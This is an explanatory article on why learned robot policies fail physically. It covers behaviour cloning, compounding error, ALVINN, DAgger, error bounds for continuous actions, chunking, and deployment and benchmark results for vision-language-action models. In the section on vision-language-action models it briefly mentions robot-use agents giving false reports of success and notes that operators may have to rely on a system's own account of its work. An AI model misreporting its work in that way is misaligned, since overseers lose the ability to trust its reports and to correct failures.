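# How learned robot policies fail in the physical world

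## What a learned robot policy is and why its errors are physical

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers long wrote these functions by hand, usually as separate programs for perception, planning and control. In a learned robot policy, one trained neural network does most of this work, taking in camera images and an instruction and producing movements. Researchers and companies have used such networks to fold laundry, clear tables and clean homes that the robot had never entered. The robots also fail, and because the policy's output is motion, a failure can drop a cup, jam a drawer or, in the worst case, injure a person.

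### What goes in and what comes out

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write a policy as a probability distribution:

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

The observation $o_t$ holds the camera images $I_t$ at time $t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ ("put the mug on the shelf") and the joint readings $q_t$, which are the angles of the arm's joints and how far the gripper is open. The network predicts an action chunk $A_t$, a short sequence of $H$ future actions, from that single observation. The formula describes a distribution because there are usually several good ways to reach for a mug.

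*$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy of this form from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy takes two or three images and returns 50 actions. Each action is a list of 18 numbers, enough to control the largest robot in the training data, which has two arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. One run of the network therefore yields 900 numbers, though for smaller robots some are just zeros.

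Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that nearly every policy that learns by imitation outputs positions, either a target angle for each joint or a target location and orientation for the hand. The output doesn't specify how hard to push, and a simpler controller converts the target positions into forces.

### Learning by copying

The usual way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. A person performs the task by steering the robot, a computer records what the sensors measured and what the person commanded, and training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded command. In its simplest form, training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average gap over $N$ recorded moments as small as possible:

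$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - A_i \rVert$$

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known rig for recording demonstrations. A person moves two small arms by hand, two larger arms copy their joint angles, and four webcams film the scene while a computer records everything 50 times a second. The training set for one task can consist of fifty demonstrations, about ten minutes of recording.

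The simple formula has a known defect when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach round the left side of a vase and half round the right, the path with the smallest average error runs through the vase. Many recent policies avoid this by learning the whole distribution of movements. During training, the $\pi_0$ network receives recorded chunks mixed with random noise and learns which direction leads from the noise back towards the recording. In use, it starts from pure noise and reaches a clean chunk in ten small steps, so it tends to end up on one side of the vase or the other.

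Neither version of the objective measures whether the task succeeded. A finger position one centimetre too high adds the same amount to the error whether the finger passes over an empty table or clips the rim of a glass. Skilled demonstrators also make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. Black and colleagues give this as a reason for training $\pi_0$ first on a broad and rougher mix of data and only then on clean recordings of the target task. Without examples of recovery, a small error can carry the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where the next error is likely to be larger. Roboticists call this compounding error, and the steering network in the next section is the classic case. A robot can also start in an unfamiliar situation because the room or the objects differ from those in the recordings. This is called distribution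 shift, and the laundry and warehouse robots illustrate it.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

Until recently, laboratories trained a separate policy for each robot, task and room, on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than the text and images used to train a language model. To make use of that larger body of data, developers of a vision-language-action model (VLA) start with a model that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, then train it further to output actions.

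The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that output its actions as text tokens, so the same network produced both words and movements. $\pi_0$ keeps a vision-language model of three billion parameters and adds a smaller network of 300 million that produces the action chunks. It was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

Training on web data mostly teaches a VLA what words and images mean. It can connect the word "egg" with the object on the counter even if few robot demonstrations involved eggs. But photo captions rarely mention how hard a gripper can squeeze an egg without breaking it. Kadam and Parsa relay the argument that a VLA learns about physics only from the robot actions in its training data. That seems hard to dispute for models trained only on images, text and demonstrations. If it is right, a VLA's fluent understanding of an instruction is weak evidence that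 it can carry it out.

A language model can also operate a robot without ever outputting motor commands. A robot-use agent is a general language model that does this by calling tools or writing code. Google introduced two such models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in October and November 2026. They plan a task, then write and run the control code for a robot arm. They come up again in the discussion of false reports of success.

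### One grasp, step by step

Take a robot arm that runs $\pi_0$ with the instruction "pick up the mug".

The inference delay is the time between taking an observation and having the actions for it. On one desktop graphics card, the network takes 73 milliseconds: 14 to encode the camera images, 32 to process them together with the instruction and the joint readings, and 27 for the ten steps from noise to actions. Sending the images over Wi-Fi to a computer elsewhere in the building adds about 13 milliseconds. Larger or slower models take longer, and Zhang and Deng put the range for VLAs at 50 to 300 milliseconds.

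Joint controllers need a new target 50 or more times a second, which leaves at most 20 milliseconds for each. No network of this size can keep up by predicting one action at a time, which is a large part of why policies predict actions in chunks. One pass produces 50 targets, enough for a second of motion. The robot executes the first 25, and then the cameras supply a new observation. Chunks also reduce the number of separate decisions. At 50 targets a second, a ten-second task takes 20 predictions instead of the 500 needed to predict each target separately.

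Below the network sits the layer that moves the arm. Each joint has a servo, a small feedback controller that compares the target angle with the actual one and computes a torque (a turning force):

$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(\text{target angle} - \text{actual angle}) + K_d\,(\text{target speed} - \text{actual speed})$$

The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ are constants that an engineer chose beforehand, and the policy cannot alter them. The torque goes to still faster loops that regulate the current in the motor. With the $\pi_0$ figures for the top two rows and Zhang and Deng's for the rest, the layers look like this:

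| Layer | What it passes down | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | a chunk of 50 position targets | one pass every half second |
| Target stream | one position target per joint | 50 per second |
| Joint servo | a torque | up to 1,000 per second |
| Torque and current loops | motor current | higher still |

The servo can thus correct the arm up to 500 times between two observations of the scene. These corrections keep the arm on its targets but carry no information about where the mug is.

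The fingers then meet the mug before they reach their target, which lies inside the mug's wall. Because they cannot reach it, the servo keeps producing torque, which grips the mug. A policy that outputs only positions can therefore control force. This is why Zhao and colleagues record the joint angles of the small arms the person holds as the actions to copy, rather than those of the larger arms that handle the objects. The person squeezes a little further than the object allows, and the difference between the two arms' joint angles encodes the force.

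The servo follows the same control law if the mug is three centimetres from where the network placed it and the fingers come down on the edge of the table. It cannot tell intended contact from an obstacle, so its torque grows with the position error until something gives way or a safety limit cuts in. Engineers can limit the force with an elastic wrist, a controller that makes the joint behave like a spring, or a force sensor used to shift the target when the arm meets resistance. All three operate below the policy, and few policies specify stiffness themselves.

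The cameras deliver a new observation half a second after the last one, and what it shows depends on what the arm has just done. This is called a closed loop. If the mug is in the gripper, the next chunk of actions lifts it. If the fingers closed on air, the policy has a chance to correct the error, provided the new image shows it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a missed grasp like this one to show that the failure itself reveals little about its cause. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable for the object, or the movement may have come too late. Closed fingers also don't prove that the gripper is holding the cup.

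*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a trade-off in how often a robot looks at its surroundings. Executing fewer actions from each chunk before looking again lets the robot respond sooner to a change, but successive chunks come from separate predictions and may disagree. One chunk may take the robot above an obstacle and the next below it, and switching between them midway makes the robot jerk.

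### Rollouts, success rates and interventions

A rollout is one attempt at a task by a policy. Most papers report the success rate, which is the share of rollouts that succeed, but observers can disagree about what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two of them scored the rollout a failure and the third scored it a success. They advise writing the criterion down beforehand in enough detail to settle such cases, and having someone other than the person who wrote it do the scoring.

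Even with a good success criterion, the measured result depends on both the policy and test conditions such as object positions, lighting and camera placement. Many papers describe these conditions in little detail or not at all.

A success rate also doesn't measure time or damage. In the shirt-folding test for $\pi_0$, a rollout may last up to about five minutes, and a shirt folded in one minute counts the same as one folded in four. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to fetching a mug still counts as successful. The benchmark *SafeManip* (2026) therefore uses four categories instead of two, classifying each rollout as safe or unsafe as well as successful or failed.

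The success rate also doesn't show how a robot failed. A robot that flips a pancake every time but cannot lift it onto the plate scores zero, and so does one that never finds the spatula, though an engineer would treat the two very differently. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask evaluators to answer yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot collided with anything, whether each arm picked up its spatula and whether the pancake turned over.

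An intervention is a human taking over, correcting or resetting a robot during its work. Counts of interventions give a rough measure of how far a robot can work alone, but they depend as much on the supervisor as on the robot, since a nervous supervisor steps in early. A supervisor who holds back lowers the count but may let an accident happen, and Gao and colleagues note this tension between autonomy and safety. In a laboratory, someone usually watches every rollout and puts the objects back afterwards. A robot at work may have no such observer, so a runtime monitor, which is a program that tracks the policy as it runs, has to detect failures, or people have to rely on the system's own account of what it did.

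### What changes when the output is motion

Six differences run through the cases.

- The world moves while the network computes. An object on a belt at half a metre per second travels almost four centimetres during the 73 milliseconds of one $\pi_0$ pass, and 25 centimetres before the next image half a second later. The robot run with added delay shows the effect.
- Sensors show only part of the state. A photograph gives the shape of a carton but not its weight, and the robot's own hand can hide the thing it reaches for. Most VLAs use only the current observation, so whatever has left the picture has left the input as well. The robots on tasks that need memory illustrate this.
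- Motion exerts force, on whatever happens to be in the way. The lawsuit over safety at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, is about this danger.
- The machine ages. A position target is right only for the servo response that the training data reflect, so the same command can produce a different movement once a gearbox has worn or a camera has shifted. The humanoid in a car plant is the example.
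- There is no undo. After a spill the robot has to carry on from the spill, a state that the demonstrations may never have included. The espresso-making robot shows what retrying and human help can do about it.
- Each test costs time. Sixty rollouts of five minutes, with a minute to reset the scene after each, take six hours, and a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts will probably not appear among them. The section on rare failures asks how much a few trials can establish.

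## Small errors that compound: a steering network trained by imitation

In the late 1980s, a Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself along a path through the campus woods. A small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) chose the steering direction from camera images. ALVINN was one of the first learned robot policies, and its designer, Dean Pomerleau, soon had to deal with compounding error.

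Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct turn, because collecting real footage in enough kinds of weather and light was impractical. He hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, since the network also had to learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

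The next version did learn from a person. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how someone drove the van at about four miles an hour for five minutes while the network learned to predict the driver's steering from an image of 30 by 32 pixels. A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the training data contains almost no images from a metre to the right of it and no examples of how to steer from there. Once the van drifted that far, its errors would compound.

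To address this, Pomerleau used software to generate the missing images. For each camera image, it produced 14 copies showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to six degrees. It also recalculated the steering for each copy, choosing the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. Training took about 50 rounds of 15 images, so about 700 of the 750 images showed the road from positions where the driver had never put the van. The trained networks drove the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour for up to half a mile, until they reached a dead end or a difficult junction.

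The method works because a road is nearly flat and the camera's position is known, so simple geometry gives both the shifted picture and the correct steering. Doing the same for a robot hand closing on a mug would be much harder, because a shifted view would include sides of the mug that the camera never saw, and the right correction would depend on which finger had already touched it.

Training on shifted images did not prevent every failure. One network learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, but swerved from side to side when Pomerleau sent it back the other way. It had learned to steer mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

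### What one mistake can cost

Two decades later, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad the drift can get. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restated the result and added a remedy.

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Then

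$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is where the expert would have been, so $\varepsilon$ applies. After that, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where $\varepsilon$ doesn't bound its error rate, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. The chance of a first mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, and that mistake can affect at most $T$ steps, so the expected total loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

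With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing for a policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. For a policy like $\pi_0$, which predicts a new chunk every half second, 100 decisions cover 50 seconds of work. The bound is this high because a policy can average 1% error on the expert's states by always erring on the first step and never again, and that first mistake can leave it lost for the whole run. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly and independently, the policy has a 63% chance of making at least one, and it spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps lost.

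| What a mistake does ($\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$) | Expected cost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Costs one step, then the policy is back on course | 1 |
| Costs up to five steps | at most 5 |
| Ruins every later step; mistakes spread evenly | about 37 |
| Ruins every later step; all mistakes fall on the first step | 100 |

Every row has the same error rate but differs in how long a mistake lasts, which a test on the expert's own data doesn't measure.

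### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues call their remedy DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An expert demonstrates the task and a policy learns from the recordings, as in ordinary cloning. The policy then does the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy encountered. A new policy trains on the original recordings and all the expert's answers so far, and the cycle repeats. In the early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

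The bound for a policy trained this way uses a quantity $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the policy controls the first few steps and the expert the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes one action. That action differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and when it does, the extra cost is at most $u$. Moving the handover from the first step to the last takes $T$ such moves, so

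$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With the same numbers and $u = 1$, the extra cost is 1 instead of 100. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, which is why the expert has to label them. This rate may be higher than the rate on clean demonstrations, because one network has to fit both normal operation and recoveries. The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a small constant and assumes enough rounds of training.

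The size of $u$ depends on the task. If an expert can bring a kart back to the middle of the track within a few steps, $u$ is small. If the wrong action drops a glass, no expert can repair it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger teaches recovery, so it doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. With plain cloning, the number of falls per lap did not go down as a human player recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen, by which time the player had labelled roughly 15,000 images. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles.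 The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one.

The gain was much smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter. Cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger 85.5%. The only earlier prediction used to read each letter is the one just before it, so a mistake has little effect on later inputs.

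A practical drawback of DAgger on a physical robot is that a half-trained policy has to move the machine while a person judges the right action without holding the controls. Many teams instead let a person take over when things go wrong and train on those corrections, as the developers of the espresso-making robot did.

### Continuous actions can be worse

The bounds above count mistakes, meaning steps where the policy's action differs from the expert's. This makes sense for a game controller with four buttons, but a joint angle will practically never match the expert's to the last decimal. By this count a robot arm is wrong at every step, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bounds are useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measure the size of the error and find that it can grow exponentially with the length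 of the task.

They prove this for conditions that look favourable to the learner:

- The physical system is smooth and predictable, but the learner doesn't know its equations.
- The system is stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. It is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.
- The expert is smooth and always does the same thing in the same state.
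- The learner sees only recordings of the expert. It can't try anything out or ask questions.
- The learned policy is "simple". It looks only at the current state, it responds smoothly, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

For some tasks that meet these conditions, the policy's error when it runs is at least

$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

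Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, the error on the expert's own data that a learner can reach with $n$ demonstrations. $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy can respond. The second term caps the growth. $1.05^H$ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. If $\varepsilon_n$ is inversely proportional to $n$, every additional 100 steps requires about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the error the same.

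The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. A boat gives a rough picture. Pushing a tiller to the left turns the boat right, while turning a wheel to the left turns it left. If the recordings show only a skipper who never leaves the course, nothing in them reveals which kind of steering the boat has. Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional version to explain the idea:

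$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t, \qquad \rho > 1$$

The state $x_t$ is the distance from the correct path, $u_t$ is the policy's action, and the sign is unknown. Close to the path, any smooth policy behaves like $u_t = kx_t$ for some $k$, so each step multiplies the error by $\rho + k$ or $-\rho + k$, depending on the sign. No $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1 in absolute value. With $\rho = 1.1$ and $k = -1.1$, the error vanishes after one step if the sign is positive. If the sign is negative, the error more than doubles at every step, and a millimetre becomes 2.7 metres after ten steps.

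In this simplified version, the error would grow even if the policy did nothing. The actual proof uses a system with more dimensions, in which doing nothing would be safe. But a policy that does nothing doesn't imitate the expert, and any simple policy that imitates the expert closely amplifies errors in one of the two systems.

This is a result about the worst case. It establishes that such tasks exist, and leaves open how many real ones resemble them. It also depends on the listed conditions, and relaxing them can break the construction:

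- A policy with memory can make a move, watch which way the system responds, and work out the sign.
- A policy whose randomness depends on the state can correct at random in one direction or the other. In the one-dimensional example, each attempt has an even chance of removing the error completely. On the rare occasions when many attempts in a row fail, the error becomes very large.
- A policy that responds abruptly can switch between the two corrections as the error grows.
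- Demonstrations that are spread widely enough around the usual path let even plain behaviour cloning succeed, with an error that grows only in proportion to $H$.
- Someone who knows the equations of the system can restrict the search to policies that keep it stable.

Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions much as $\pi_0$ does, have the second property. They only partly avoid the problem, because Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a weaker lower bound for a broad class of smooth random policies. The problem is worse for systems that are unstable on their own, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, where the factor becomes $2^H$. With enough dimensions, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings avoids this factor, whatever kind of policy it produces.

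### Why a low training error can mislead

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult system and trained policies on it. During one run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out expert data fell while the policy's rollouts got worse. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way.

Held-out expert data tests the policy only where the expert went. It gives almost no information about how the policy responds a centimetre to the side, which determines whether a small error shrinks or grows. Two networks can have the same error on the recordings, yet one may correct a small deviation while the other amplifies it. An engineer who picks the network with the lowest validation error may therefore pick one that steers worse. Running rollouts is the dependable check, but it is slow on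 real hardware for the reasons given in the previous section.

The simulated system was designed to be an extreme case, but the kart's extra laps support the same conclusion on a task that wasn't designed to be difficult. Lower training error still often comes with a better policy, and a network that can't reproduce the demonstrations at all is unlikely to do the task.

### Looking less often, and demonstrating with noise

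In the same simulation, diffusion policies did better when they executed chunks of four or eight actions than when they chose one action at a time. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove why this can happen in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They show that chunks can stop errors from compounding, even when the policy sees the complete state and the expert has only one way of doing the task. This adds to the usual arguments for chunks, which are that they give a slow network time to compute and help it plan ahead.

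The argument depends on the exact definition of stability. Take two copies of a system that start a small distance apart and receive the same commands. In a stable system, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t$ times the original gap, where $C$ is at least 1 and $\rho$ is below 1. With $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the gap may be 1.8 times as large after one step. From the seventh step on it is certain to be smaller than the original, and after 25 steps it is at most about 14% of its original size. A policy that observes the system after every step reacts to the gap while it may still be growing, and a wrong reaction adds to it. If the policy instead executes a long enough chunk of actions before observing again, the system will have removed most of the error by then.

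This fits robot arms fairly well, because an arm whose servos hold it to position targets is a stable system. The guarantee is less convincing for the objects the arm handles. If a finger pushes a mug aside, the mug stays there, and a long chunk keeps moving the arm towards the mug's old position. Long chunks also make the robot act on older observations, as discussed in the section on the robot run with added delay.

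For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. This resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, but the deviations really happen and nobody has to calculate the right response. It also doesn't need DAgger's repeated rounds. The proof covers noise of a fixed size, equally strong in all directions.

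Their experiments include two common simulated test bodies. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, enough noise improved the cloned policy about as much as the more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. On Humanoid, noise was more reliable. DAgger sometimes did worse there because its early policies performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use for training. In a separate test on an artificial stable system, errors grew exponentially when the policy looked at the state frequently but stayed under control when it executed longer chunks of actions.

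In these simulations, the policy reads the state directly, without a camera, and nothing breaks when the humanoid falls over. On a real arm, noise large enough to teach a useful recovery may also knock over the glass, so whoever records the demonstrations has to choose the noise level with the most fragile object in mind.

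## Unfamiliar rooms and objects: robots in a laundry and a warehouse

In a San Francisco laundromat, a robot from the start-up Weave Robotics folds customers' clothes. In warehouses across the United States, robots from another company, Ultra, pack online orders. The robots run $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$, Physical Intelligence's successors to its $\pi_0$ policy, after fine-tuning, or further training on recordings of one particular job. Both companies describe their results in an account that Physical Intelligence (2026) published in February.

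The work changes from one item to the next. Weave's robot gets T-shirts, long-sleeved shirts, shorts and trousers in all sizes and fabrics, and one slightly misplaced corner can spoil the finished fold. Ultra's robots handle many kinds of goods and packaging that changes shape in the gripper, and their workflows differ between customers. When a policy gets stuck, a remote operator helps.

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) cites Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as the source for the laundry robot's 92% autonomy and the warehouse robot's rate of 165 items an hour. Ultra also reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift and a higher success rate with $\pi_{0.6}$ than with $\pi_{0.5}$.

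For the laundry, Physical Intelligence defines autonomy as a percentage of total time. At 92%, the robot works without help for all but about five minutes of each hour. Those five minutes could be one long intervention or about thirty ten-second corrections, which would be very different work for the operator. The measure also doesn't count a bad fold against the robot if nobody corrects it, so it can't be used as a success rate.

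Weave also compared two versions of $\pi_{0.6}$, both fine-tuned for laundry. Only one had Weave's recordings in its earlier, general training. That version had 42% fewer episodes per load in which the robot missed two or more grasps in a row, and it needed half as many interventions. The comparison suggests that many of the remaining errors came from unfamiliarity with Weave's robots, garments or sites. All these figures come from Physical Intelligence and two of its customers, who have a commercial interest in them, and none comes from an independent test.

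### What stays the same at work

A workplace also keeps a lot constant. Weave's first home robot, Isaac 0, has a stationary base, and its owner leaves the laundry on a table next to it, according to New Atlas, so it never has to find the laundry basket or get past a chair. The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that this is typical, because a robot needs a success rate of roughly 97% to 99.9% to be useful, and the easiest way to reach that is to narrow the task.

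The essay illustrates the size of the problem with a count. A mobile robot with two arms needs about 18 numbers to describe its position, and every loose object adds six more. If each number can take ten values, the number of possible arrangements with $N$ objects is

$$10^{18+6N}$$

This is $10^{24}$ for one object and $10^{78}$ for ten. Most of these arrangements never occur, and a network doesn't have to see every one to handle it. But the count shows why a table with one garment is much easier to cover with recordings than a kitchen.

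The essay concludes that makers learn little from most deployed robots that carries over to other tasks, because a robot that succeeds nearly every time seldom encounters anything new. It makes an exception for homes, where new situations keep turning up. Ultra is more optimistic and says that each intervention provides data for the next model. Both can be right, because Weave's comparison shows that recordings from a job help with that same job, while the essay's conclusion is about other jobs.

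### Where robots work reliably

In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how well robots can perform 14 tasks without human control.

| Rating | Industry | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In production | picking and placing varied items | | underwater inspection |
| Pilot | | | carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
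| Validated in the lab | sorting packages on a belt | folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom | |
| Significant limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | |
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture | cooking simple meals | |

Robots do best at navigation because small errors matter less. A robot can cross a room while ten centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass with that much error. Picking items in a warehouse works because the operator can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

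The evidence behind the ratings varies in quality. The estimate of over 99% reliability for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists. For underwater vehicles, Rivière and Denain infer high reliability from years of commercial use. The rating for package sorting is based on an uncut one-hour video from Figure, in which a humanoid handled about 95% of packages correctly at a quarter of human speed.

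A laundry robot's success depends heavily on what it has to fold. DYNA Robotics, another start-up, reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and that its robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Napkins and towels are nearly identical rectangles, so folding them is close to working in the controlled conditions of a factory.

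Rivière and Denain call transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, the main bottleneck, and they found that few demonstrations test it. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. Physical Intelligence says that $\pi_{0.6}$ folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and that $\pi_{0.5}$, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in other homes, though often not on the first try. A new room may be easier for a robot to handle than a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it.

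The assessment appeared two weeks before the Weave and Ultra account. Its rating, "validated in the lab", is for robots that work without human control. Weave's commercial laundry robots don't contradict that rating because they still rely on remote operators.

### What goes wrong in familiar conditions

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) provides a baseline for how often policies fail in a familiar setting. Yu and Qiu tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap open-source tabletop arm. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, fine-tuned each policy on them and ran 20 trials per policy and task, 320 in all. The tests used the same arm as the demonstrations and similar object positions.

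Even so, the best policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in only 56% of its trials, and the weakest in about a third. Moving a pen from left to right worked in 70% to 95% of trials, depending on the policy. Putting a pink block on a plate and removing the other blocks worked in 3 of 80 trials.

Yu and Qiu labelled the failures in two broad categories:

- **Execution failures** are unstable grasps and loops in which the robot repeats a movement without getting anywhere. The rate is the average of the two.
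- **Semantic failures** are cases in which the robot's behaviour no longer fits the state of the world, for instance when the arm goes on to the box after the gripper has failed to pick anything up.

Execution errors appeared in 91% to 100% of each policy's failed trials. Semantic errors ranged from 46% for $\pi_{0.5}$ to 98% for ACT, a policy without language pretraining. These shares overlap heavily, although the paper describes giving each failed trial a single main label. The overlap makes physical sense because one missed grasp can cause all three symptoms: the hand closes on air, the arm carries nothing to the box, and then it returns and tries again. The percentages therefore can't separate problems of understanding from problems of movement.

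Keeping hold of objects seems to be the main difficulty on this arm, which has imprecise motors and play in its joints. All 18 of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures on the block-sorting task involved an unstable grasp, even though the task appears to test language. Only 5 also involved a mismatch with the state of the world. When something went wrong, $\pi_{0.5}$ recovered in 8 of 26 cases, and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, in 1 of 31.

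### Familiar parts in new combinations

In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) used the same type of arm to test VLAs on instructions and scenes slightly beyond their training data. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations, fine-tuned five VLAs on them and ran 2,892 rollouts. Two of the VLAs did so badly on familiar material that the researchers ran the full set of 900 rollouts only with the other three: $\pi_{0.5}$, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T-N1.7.

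The test differs only slightly from the training data. Every object, movement and spatial term in the test also occurs in training, but some combinations of term and object do not. For example, the policies learn from instructions about the largest object and from demonstrations with a green block, but never from an instruction in which the green block is the largest object. The room, lighting and cameras stay the same.

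Success fell from 68–73% on familiar combinations to 41–52% on new ones. The table adds up the results of the three policies.

| Task | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Main failure with new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a given number of objects in the bowl | 35 of 60 | 0 of 150 | no action (148 of 150 failures) |
| Pick the object in a given position in a row | 26 of 60 | 71 of 150 | wrong object (74 of 79) |
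| Pick the object in a given state, e.g. upside down | 51 of 60 | 73 of 150 | right kind of object, wrong one of two (75 of 77) |
| Place an object to the left, right, front or back of another | 43 of 60 | 100 of 150 | varied, often wrong placement |
| Pick the largest or smallest object | 53 of 60 | 88 of 150 | varied |
| Pick the object closest to, furthest from or between others | 43 of 60 | 79 of 150 | varied |

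The drop varied by task. Picking by position in a row was no worse with new combinations, though it was poor to begin with, while performance on the counting task collapsed completely. Even excluding the counting task, $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 71% to 49%.

Tien-Smith and colleagues sorted the failed rollouts into nine modes. In three, the policy made a wrong choice at the start: it took no action, went for the wrong kind of object, or chose the wrong object of the right kind. In four, the movement failed because the robot couldn't grasp the object, dropped it, couldn't let go of it, or drifted off course. In the other two, objects ended up in the wrong place or number, or the rollout ran out of time.

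To check whether the arm could do the movement, the researchers repeated 120 of the scenes with an instruction that named the target, such as "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl", instead of describing where it was. Success rose from 42–61% to 82–89%. Most failures in these scenes therefore came from choosing what to do, whereas most in Yu and Qiu's trials came from carrying out the movement. Which kind dominates seems to depend on the task and the policy's training.

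The policies also failed to decline impossible requests. When the instruction specified a cup in a state that no cup on the table was in, or a position in the row that didn't exist, all three policies moved anyway in every one of 120 rollouts. In a home, a robot asked for a missing item could bring the user a different one.

### How an unfamiliar scene becomes a wrong motion

A VLA learns which joint targets go with which images and words, usually without a separate step that measures an object's position in centimetres. A change in the images or words can shift the targets.

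**Camera.** If somebody knocks a camera one metre above a table by two degrees, every object appears to move about 3.5 centimetres. A network that has only seen the old view will tend to misplace the hand by that distance, which is enough to miss a mug handle. A second camera on the wrist can show the error as the hand gets closer, and the policy can correct it if its training data taught it to. The section on the humanoid in a car plant covers cameras that shift gradually.

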